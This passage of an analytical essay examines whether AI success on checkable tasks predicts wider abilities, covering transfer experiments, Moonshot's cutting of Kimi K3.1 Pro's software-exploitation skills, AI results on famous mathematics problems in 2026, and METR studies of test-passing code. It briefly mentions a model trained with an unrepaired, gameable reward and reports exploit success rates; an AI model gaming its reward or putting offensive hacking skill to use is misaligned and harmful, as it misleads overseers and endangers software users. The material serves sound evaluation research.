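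Cheng and colleagues tested for elicitation by giving models many attempts at each problem. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version when both had 64 attempts, so training had mainly made the model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, training let models solve puzzles that the base models could not solve in any number of attempts tested.

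Zebra puzzles also provide a case where a model's mathematics and science scores failed to predict its performance on another task. Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5 on AIME, against 34.9 for Guru-32B, a model trained on all six subjects. It also did better on graduate-level science, with 55.7 against 50.6. But on zebra puzzles it scored 0.5, against 45.2. The puzzle test gives partial credit, so even guesses should earn something, and a score that low probably reflects trouble with the answer format as well as weak reasoning.

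Within mathematics and code, training on other subjects raised scores much more on easier tests than on harder ones. A model trained on hard mathematics problems scored 5.9 points higher on AIME than one trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming. On a harder programming test, the two models scored almost the same. Training a model on ever harder problems may therefore improve its results on those problems but lead to less improvement elsewhere.

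### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

Those experiments mostly measured transfer from one crisp task to another. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on mathematics also improves open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. Mathematics and conversation training normally differ in both the questions and the reward, so they varied these separately and kept the learning algorithm and the number of questions (5,000) the same. The mathematics reward came from a program that rewarded correct final answers, and the conversation reward came from a *reward model*, a separate model trained on people's preferences to score whole responses.

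The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
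| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics produced 45% of the gain on AlpacaEval that training on conversation did, and 71% of the gain on Arena-Hard. Training on conversation produced 93% of the gain on MATH500 that training on mathematics did, but only 61% of the gain on AIME, so again the harder mathematics test benefited less from training on something else.

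More checkable questions did not close the gap in conversation. General-Reasoner-4B trained on 46 times as many questions, drawn from several subjects, but scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, almost the same as the model trained on mathematics. Using the reward model on the mathematics problems raised the score only from 29.9 to 34.3, while using it on broader questions from the web raised the score to 47.8. Most of the improvement required both open-ended questions and a reward for the overall quality of responses.

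Elicitation probably accounts for part of the 45% and 71%, since a base model that has barely learned to answer requests will converse better after almost any training that makes it answer. Most of the gains in mathematics and code appeared with only 1,000 questions, which also suggests that the model learned little that was new. On MATH500, though, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so tidier formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement.

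Another language model assigned the conversation scores. It and the reward model may favour similar responses, which would inflate the scores of the model trained on conversation. That model still led after an adjustment for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8 on Arena-Hard), but the adjustment cannot remove every shared preference. Conversational quality, as rated by a model, is also very different from research judgement.

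*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) found that training on one kind of professional work improved performance on others. Reinforcement learning on medical tasks raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 0.189 to 0.255 on a benchmark of finance and law, and from 0.345 to 0.425 on another that included chemistry and consulting. A version trained with an unrepaired reward gained only 0.012 on finance and law, compared with 0.066.

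The experiment closest to theorem-proving gave less encouraging results. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to solve mathematical proof tasks with the help of textbooks, then tested them on searching for information and on learning from material supplied with a question. Models that had practised with a fixed set of retrieved passages were worse at searching than the original model. Models that had learned to consult the textbook for themselves improved by 4.5 points at reasoning with specialist knowledge, but every trained model got worse at carrying out procedures. Experiments that train a model on formal proofs in Lean and then measure other kinds of work are hard to find, so the inference people most often draw from AI proofs has little direct experimental support.

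### Transfer depends on direction and on the model

Unlike a correlation, transfer between two abilities can be stronger in one direction than the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning, and calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each model on the other three subjects. Nine of the 12 combinations beat the base model. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on, but it was the hardest to improve by training on anything else, and training on database queries made models worse at it.

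This conflicts with the results of Cheng and colleagues and of Yin and colleagues, whose models improved at mathematics after training on other things. The starting model may explain the difference. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave the same mathematics training to a Qwen3 model and to Google's Gemma-3. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. Even an evaluator who knew exactly how a developer had trained a new model on mathematics could not use an experiment on a different model to predict how that training would affect the new model's other skills.

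Some studies found that training on one subject improved performance in areas that seem remote from it. *LegalOne* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on legal data alone unexpectedly improved general reasoning. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding physics problems to mathematics training improved results in law, engineering and chemistry. These gains are evidence that skills don't each need entirely separate training, but both studies measured them on exam-style benchmarks, where a general habit of working through a question before answering would help in any subject.

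### Removing the training for one skill

Another way to test how closely two skills are linked is to leave out the training for one and see how much of it appears anyway. The Chinese developer Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model's ability to break into software rose steadily during training, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It then removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

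Moonshot compared the released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills, using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports success rates of 90.5% for the version without the cuts, 81% for the released model and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

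Training with the security material raised the score by 57.2 points over K3, and training without it raised the score by 47.7, about 83% as much. Percentages understate differences near the top of a scale, and removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. On a log-odds scale, which allows for this, training without the material produced 73% of the improvement. On either measure, most of the new hacking skill came with the rest of the training, which is understandable because finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it are largely programming skills.

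But the test does not show that hacking is inseparable from programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so it probably kept whatever K3 already knew about security. The filter may also have missed relevant material. A developer that excluded security material from the beginning might see a much larger drop.

K3 itself suggests that a model can have one of the two skills without the other. It did well on general benchmarks but was much weaker at exploiting software in a July 2026 assessment by UK and US government institutes (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). TechInformed reported that it failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. One possible reason, according to The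 Decoder, is that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of one of Anthropic's models, as a US official had alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. The allegation and the explanation are both unproven. If they are right, K3 learned the skills present in the outputs it imitated but not the neighbouring skill missing from them, much as imitation produced narrow gains in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

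### What the experiments imply about a single ability

Training on one subject helped some other subjects but not all of them. The deep explanation predicts that it would help all of them, and the contingent explanation predicts that it would help none. Mathematics training helped programming about as much as conversation training did, helped conversation about half as much, and did almost nothing for zebra puzzles. Thomson's theory of overlapping processes fits this pattern better than either explanation.

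Developers' choice of training data evidently matters too. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on an even mixture of all six subjects did about as well in each as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. A developer that trains on every subject can therefore raise scores in all of them together, even where training on one subject does little to improve another.

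A defender of the deep explanation can reply that the experiments tested the wrong kind of training. If a general ability exists, it may come from a model's size and its original training on vast amounts of text, and none of the controlled comparisons varied these. Brief training afterwards might only change how the model uses that ability. This objection limits what uneven transfer can prove. But developers now put a large and growing share of their effort into later training, so a record-breaking success may result in large part from training whose gains transfer unevenly.

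To judge an agent that was trained on the source task, we need to estimate how much of its gain carries over to the target ability. It is reasonable to assume that most of the gain carries over to simple programming. None of the experiments described here measured research skill, so they don't provide a figure for it.

### The distance from these models to the frontier

The largest model in the controlled comparisons had 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. It isn't clear how transfer changes with size. In Huan and colleagues' survey, the larger of two otherwise similar models lost less on non-reasoning tasks, and *LegalOne* recommends large models for the same reason. But *MedCalc-R1* found that supervised fine-tuning harmed larger models more.

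The training runs were also short. Each of Yin and colleagues' main runs took about three hours on eight processors, and Huan and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning after 140 steps. A short run on a base model may mostly elicit abilities the model already has, which improves performance on many tasks but soon stops producing gains. A leading model has already made those gains, so further training on proofs might transfer less. On the other hand, a much longer run might build general habits, such as checking one's own work, that a short run cannot.

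The targets were nearly all benchmarks with short questions, and AI judges scored the open-ended ones. None involved choosing a research question, weighing conflicting experiments, or doing work that people cannot reliably judge. A closer test would be to train a leading model on formal proofs alone, then ask experts to compare its research plans with those of the same model without that training, not telling them which was which. Moonshot's comparison of two versions of K3.1 Pro shows that a developer can run such an experiment on a model near the frontier.

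## Mathematics from contest problems to research

The closest thing to a full-scale test of the inference is AI's progress in mathematics from 2024 to 2026. AI systems went from Olympiad problems to some of the most famous open problems in the field, and mathematicians recorded what they expected next as this happened. This test is less controlled than a training experiment because developers changed the models, the training and the number of copies together, but it covers the strongest systems, which the training experiments did not.

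### Specialised provers and general models

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its programs had together solved four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The main one, AlphaProof, searches for proofs in Lean. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the programs needed up to three days for some of them.

AlphaProof's success implied little about its abilities outside mathematics. The program produces Lean proofs and cannot plan an experiment or review a paper, so the prior probability that it could do research was practically zero, and its success could not have raised that probability much. Even within mathematics, its success was only a moderate guide to what else it could do. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted.

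A year later, several AI models solved five of the six Olympiad problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Models of this kind also write software and answer questions about medicine or law. Because scores on such tasks are correlated across models, a general model's success in mathematics is evidence of other abilities in a way that AlphaProof's was not.

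### What Olympiad success led to

Many people doubted that the 2025 results meant much for research. Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so success on them did not necessarily mean that AI would make important progress on open questions, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) noted. After the 2025 Olympiad, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, discussed the matter with two Epoch AI researchers in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Asked for the hardest problem that AI could solve, Litt offered Olympiad gold as a good baseline for what to expect. The title suggests that AI's strengths in mathematics could stay uneven for years.

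The first research results were on the problems of Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 of them went from open to solved over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, though in some cases people had only rediscovered an old solution. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reported that AI had helped to solve about 50 by late March 2026, a few of them without human involvement. On 17 October 2026, the site listed 576 of 1,221 problems (47.2%) as resolved, up from 35.5% when Willems began tracking them in *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

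More famous problems followed from May. The table gives the main results, all from 2026.

| Date | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart | An OpenAI model |
| 19 July | Counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, on when polynomial maps are reversible | Levent Alpöge with Claude Fable 5 |
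| 1 August | Ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science | An internal version of OpenAI's Astra |
| September | The Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| 6 October | Results on 372 open problems | An internal OpenAI model |
| October | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, separately |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with internal Claude models |

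Computer scientists had based many results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that Claude found the core algorithm with no human input.

The inference from Olympiad problems to open ones therefore held. Ten months after the gold medals, a general model disproved a major conjecture, and six months later the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. Whether an answer was already known mattered much less than the doubters had supposed. Litt's baseline was soon far too low, as Litt acknowledged. In *A beginning for mathematics*, an essay of 13 September, Litt (2026) wrote that AI systems were now resolving major open questions on their own. Litt found it hard to imagine the trend continuing for another year, but expected it to. The forecast has held for the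 twelve weeks since then, though it has nine months left to run.

Specialists did no better at predicting progress on individual problems. One of the ten August results concerns how many points are needed to guarantee that, if every pair is linked in one of k colours, some three points have links all of the same colour. The model proved that this number grows faster than exponentially in k. Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal, wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) that he had not necessarily expected to see that settled in his lifetime. In October, OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, said nobody had imagined proving that without proving the whole hypothesis.

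The inference that held was from one crisp task to another, and developers were working hard on mathematics throughout. On the contingent explanation, the Olympiad medals predicted later success partly because they were evidence of how much effort developers were putting into proofs. The medals would have predicted less well if developers had then lost interest.

### A count of famous problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked when mathematicians or machines resolved each one. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. This count helps show how unusual 2026 was, which a list of headlines cannot do because someone could assemble an impressive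 list for most decades.

An advantage of this method is that the list comes from the literature and not from an AI company. A developer that announces the ten problems its model happened to solve can't be accused of choosing easy ones if they rank among the most discussed. But papers mention problems that have a name and a precise statement. Vaguer questions, such as what the right general theory of a subject would look like, rarely appear on the list, so the count measures progress only on precisely stated problems. The count also ignores the number of attempts, so a problem solved by the thousandth agent to try it counts the same as one solved by the first.

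Other measures of mathematical output are harder to interpret. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that paper submissions in some areas doubled in less than a year. It judges that mathematical discovery has probably sped up, but that the value of the extra work is hard to estimate.

### Successes without a denominator

When OpenAI announced the ten August results, it gave the cost of the successful attempts. Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. In *OpenAI, updated*, Calegari (blogging as Persiflage, 2026) repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%, and mentioned that the failures included Millennium Prize problems. Five weeks later OpenAI announced a solution to one of those, which shows how quickly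 a known failure can go out of date.

Terence Tao discussed the problem in a 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, says he identified four gaps in the evidence from announced results. Developers report successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and don't say how much mathematicians guided the work. It is also often unclear how much of a solution already existed in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom added a fifth gap, that nobody tries different models on the same problems.

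They built a benchmark to fill all of these gaps except the one about existing literature. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on the Erdős site for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models each worked alone on every problem, with the same software and a budget of $300 per problem, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other models solved none. With so few successes, Astra's true rate on such problems could be from about 0.4% to 10%, and its lead over the others could be luck.

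Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a list of unsolved problems, each with a program, called a verifier, that can recognise a correct solution. Epoch AI asked the mathematicians who contributed the 14 pilot problems to grade them from moderately interesting to a major breakthrough. By the end of July 2026, the list had 50 problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the announced results proved AI can make highly significant contributions to research, but didn't show how common such results were among problems of interest. With a fixed list, readers can see what share of the problems AI has solved. Understanding AI reported that by early August AI had solved three of the 50, mostly less interesting ones.

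However, Epoch AI has removed two problems that AI had solved from the list. In March 2026 it dropped one with an AI-generated solution because it judged that no solution would be worth publishing. In July it removed a problem about hypergraphs that it had decided was not notable enough. Dahlgren had reported in March that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could all solve that problem. There are good reasons to list only notable results, but with those two problems restored, the early August figure would be five of 52, or 10%, instead of 6%. A benchmark will tend to understate progress if its editors can remove solved problems for being too minor.

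The table lists these rates with others. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten problems in a test called First Proof. Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten received a passing grade across four AI systems.

| Problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August results (rumoured total) | about 500 | 10 | 2% |
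| Erdős problems, Chaudhuri and colleagues | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom (GPT-6 Astra) | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, early August | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October results | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| First Proof, four systems together | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The rates differ mainly because the problems, budgets and models differ, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Even the 9% rate depends on what counts as a solution. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 problems had full solutions and another 27% had solutions to special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate to about 6%. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

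Failed attempts also add to the computing time per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average October result at about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts each used as much, the total is closer to 32 hours per result.

So solving one problem did not mean the agent could reliably solve similar ones. An agent that has just solved a famous problem will probably fail at the next one of the same standing if it gets a single attempt and a modest budget. This doesn't show that the agent is weaker than people, since everyone who had tried these problems had failed. A 3% success rate at $300 per problem also doesn't show the limit of what the same model could do as part of a team of 10,000.

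### How much of the work was the machine's

Human guidance also complicates the inference, because if a mathematician chose the approach, the success is partly evidence about the mathematician. This problem affects the October results least. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

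Epoch AI at first labelled each solved problem as either human or AI, using the AI label only if the core ideas were unambiguously the machine's. Huang and colleagues then solved a problem about a symmetry structure called the Mathieu group M23, with AI help. One of them said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and machine reasoning. Epoch AI recorded this as a human solution in August, then in September added a third label, "human + AI", for problems in which AI was instrumental but had not worked alone. It recommended counting these as AI solutions in any analysis that needs only two categories.

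The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would belong under the third label. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Persiflage wrote that Alpöge was perhaps better than anyone at getting AI to prove new theorems, but could not tell how much of this came from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. Until someone separates the two, the proof is strong evidence about what a gifted mathematician can do with Claude, but weaker evidence about what Claude would do alone.

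### The kinds of mathematics that models do well

For nearly all the famous problems that AI had solved by August 2026, the solution was a counterexample, so Gowers asked whether language models are especially good at finding them. Counterexamples are hard to define, though. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. This refutes the claim that there are exceptions beyond every number, so one could describe the theorem as a counterexample, namely a number beyond which there are no exceptions. Nobody would, because all the difficulty lies in proving that every larger odd number is such a sum. Anyone with a theory that models are good at counterexamples would have to say which results count, and then explain why models should be better at those.

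Gowers noted that models could also prove difficult theorems already, and later results confirmed this. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So the type of problem a system solves first can be a poor guide to its limits.

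Gowers also gave a reason to think that models had not yet overtaken people at every part of mathematics. Models work much faster than people, so if they were better at everything, they would produce a flood of results, and in August there was no flood. Two months later there was, so that reason no longer holds. The flood does not prove that models are better at everything, though, because a system could produce hundreds of theorems and still be worse than people at other parts of a mathematician's work.

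### Puzzles and ideas

Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, divides mathematics into solving puzzles, which means finding a proof or an answer to a stated problem, and generating ideas, which means inventing concepts. Inventing concepts is easy to do badly. Goedecke, a software engineer, argues that most new concepts are worthless and gives an invented example, the "Goedecke set" of numbers whose digits add up to a prime. Mathematicians can take decades to learn which concepts are valuable, and they judge a concept partly by whether it helps solve old puzzles.

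Among people, solving famous puzzles went together with generating new ideas, because the puzzles usually required them. A mathematician who solved one had probably generated some, so outsiders could reward the solution and trust that they were rewarding the ideas. If an AI system can reach the solution "the hard way", by a long argument with no new concept in it, its success is about as likely without the ability to generate new ideas as with it, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Goedecke compares this to Goodhart's law.

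Almost five thousand mathematicians, including 25 Fields medallists, have signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Goedecke quotes. It calls problem-solving only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warns that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. This is partly a view about what mathematics is for, which no experiment could settle. But the declaration also relies on the empirical claim that AI systems solve problems without producing ideas people can use.

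Goedecke is unsure whether that claim is true, and the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI judged in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that developing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. October's proof about the zeta function used a new sieve, a tool for filtering numbers, but the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and one commentator described its originality as "nothing much".

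Another of the October results concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether some algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not define the whole numbers within the fractions by a formula of the right kind. The model's proof does not need such a formula, although it depends on two other new results from the same release. Getting around this obstacle surely took an idea of some sort, even if not a theory.

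Most human research also uses known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom place AI solutions on a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces an answer already in the literature. Towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research, and many of the 2026 results lie in that direction. Success on open problems has been good evidence that a model can combine existing ideas well, but there is little support so far for inferring that it can found new theories. That inference takes time to judge, because Epoch AI expects to learn whether a solution contained new theory only by studying it afterwards.

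### Exposition, checking and everyday research

Writing a proof that other people can learn from has clearly lagged behind finding one, so anyone who inferred from the quality of the theorems that the papers would be good was wrong. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who tried to read the October paper on one of his favourite problems (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). He found it so unintelligible that "it would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. This is one reader's view of one paper, but OpenAI promised with the same release to improve the exposition, citations and presentation of future papers.

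Checking an argument that has no Lean proof is a similar case. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, uses language models to find references, suggest approaches and attempt proofs, and reports in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that the models still need considerable supervision. Idrissi gives any promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically as well. The models' objections save time, but their agreement doesn't show that the argument is right, because their errors are not independent.

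In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight estimates the overall gain from current AI at about 50%, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Doing mathematics also includes thinking of theorems to prove, writing them up and reorganising the material until it is clear, and AI remains fairly bad at some of this. Similarly, a flight ten times as fast would not make the whole journey from London to Rome nearly ten times as fast, because the traveller must still get to the airport and wait to board.

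The arithmetic is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

When s is very large, a gain of 50% means that f is about a third, so AI has taken over roughly a third of dynomight's work. To double the output, it would have to take over half. Inferring "AI does research many times faster" from "AI proves theorems many times faster" would have been badly wrong for dynomight's work in October 2026.

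The estimate is one person's impression, and it assumes that mathematicians keep their old way of working. As dynomight points out, if batteries suddenly cost a hundredth as much, people would rebuild the energy system around them. Similarly, mathematicians who reorganised their work around proofs that are easy to get might gain far more than 50%, although those who want to understand the results will still be limited by how fast they can learn.

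### Choosing what matters

When proofs take little effort to produce, the choice of problem matters more. Tao (2026) observed that anyone can produce unlimited open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but that nearly all of them are unfruitful because they reveal no connections or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from attempting them. Tao compared a field running out of fruitful problems to a country short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. On this view, a system that could solve every problem it was given would still need someone, or something, to pick the fruitful ones.

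Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that the main work of mathematicians is now deciding which questions are worth asking. For a long time, someone who proved a difficult theorem did not have to worry much about its significance, because people took the difficulty as evidence of it. Braverman argues that machines have broken this link, so the mathematical community must now judge significance openly. Changing the standard is no more dishonest than lowering the price of gold after someone discovers how to make it. AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but Braverman considers it a matter of principle that a machine cannot decide what matters to people.

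That argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is about who has authority. If mathematics is valuable because of what people find worthwhile in it, then people decide what is valuable, however capable AI systems become. Success at proving theorems can't count against this claim, because it isn't about ability. The second is about whether an AI system can predict which questions mathematicians will find fruitful ten years from now. Braverman's principle doesn't settle this. A system might predict very well and still have no authority over what is valuable, just as a good adviser to a government has no authority to make its decisions.

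Only the claim about skill matters for inferring research ability, and the record contains almost no evidence on it. In the best-known cases, people chose the problems or took them from lists that other people had compiled. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk at an OpenAI summit, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which the gap proves serious and mathematical progress stalls even though AI has become robustly superhuman at mathematics. Litt was clear that this was not a prediction.

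### Whether the other abilities follow later

The opposing view is that AI systems will also learn to choose problems, develop new theories and explain mathematics clearly, only later. *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, which Borretti wrote the day after OpenAI announced the August results, lists the reasons people would give for thinking that nothing essential had changed and explains how events would probably refute each one. Goedecke likewise gives almost no weight to the idea that language models are inherently unable to generate ideas, because for three years people have named things that models could never do, and models have done them within months. The record gives this view some support. By Litt's reckoning, AI systems went from unreliable addition to solving major open problems in three years.

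Advice about where people should work has also become outdated quickly. On 14 November 2026 the Fields medallist Michael Freedman recommended leaving loose ends to AI and concentrating on the largest problems, adding that any problem an AI solved outright had not been hard enough (Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the largest open problems, came six days later. Since Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for months, one could also read the proof as an example of what Freedman recommended.

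The argument from past surprises has a weakness, however. Most of them involved tasks whose answers a program can check, such as adding numbers, winning Olympiad medals and proving conjectures, so developers can train on them directly. Nobody has an equivalent check for whether a question is fruitful, so earlier successes are weaker evidence about that ability than about proving the next hard theorem. The training experiments suggest that some of the gain would carry over anyway, though they give no reason to expect all of it would. In those experiments, practice at mathematics improved models' conversation about half as much as direct practice did.

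A prediction that an ability will follow "with a delay" also needs a date, because otherwise it could never be shown wrong. The gap between Olympiad gold and the first major conjecture was ten months. If theory-building and problem choice lag behind proofs by about as long, they should be visible by about March 2027. The complaints about exposition and supervision date from October 2026, only five months after that conjecture, which is too soon to count against the argument.

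Exposition would be the easiest of these abilities to test. Researchers could give one group of mathematicians an AI's account of a proof and another group a human's, then test how well each group understands the argument. To test problem choice, researchers could collect questions from models and from mathematicians and hide the source of each. Experts could rank the questions immediately, but their rankings might reflect current fashion, so it would be more reliable to check which questions had led to further work five or ten years later. Until someone runs such a test, success at proving theorems is at most indirect evidence that an AI system can choose theorems worth proving.

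## From test tasks to real work and dangerous abilities

Researchers have best measured how far success on tests carries over to useful work in the field of software. Automated tests give a clear-cut result because they run the code and check what it does. Whether a project would want the code is less clear-cut, because other people also have to read and maintain it. METR, the independent evaluator that measures time horizons, has judged the same AI-written code both ways.

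### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to be added to the project as it stood.

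The 38% was roughly what you would expect from METR's earlier work, since the same model succeeded about half the time on other automatically graded tasks that take people an hour. Success on one set of automatically graded tasks was therefore a fair guide to success on another. But the tests didn't catch other faults in the work. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. These faults were about as common among the 11 submissions that failed, so passing had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that the agent had done the rest of the job, although four submissions is a very small sample.

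Code that isn't ready to merge can still save time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a passing submission, about a third of the time the original developers took. The agent also had only basic tools, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

METR (2026) published a larger comparison in March, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, and Epoch AI describes it as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into three of those projects, reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who or what had written the AI fixes. They would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided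 each model's merge rate by 68% to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency.

Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The average merge rate was 24 percentage points below the average test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some rejections were for untidy code, but others were for bugs that the tests had missed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of passing fixes (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code was substantially worse.

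Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at rejected fixes for 27 bugs and found a valid fix for only one bug.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments, and better instructions might have removed many of the faults. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. Merge rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the study can't show whether the gap was closing.

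Evaluators can still infer a model's ability at real work from its test score once someone has measured a gap like this. If they know that maintainers accept about half of the fixes that pass the tests, they can lower the next model's score accordingly, as long as that model resembles the ones in the study. Nobody has a comparable correction for inferring research ability from success at proofs.

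### Whether AI makes developers faster

A fix that a maintainer would accept may still not save anyone time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this directly in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor. The researchers measured the effect as

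average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

AI increased the time the developers took by 19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. Before starting, they had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

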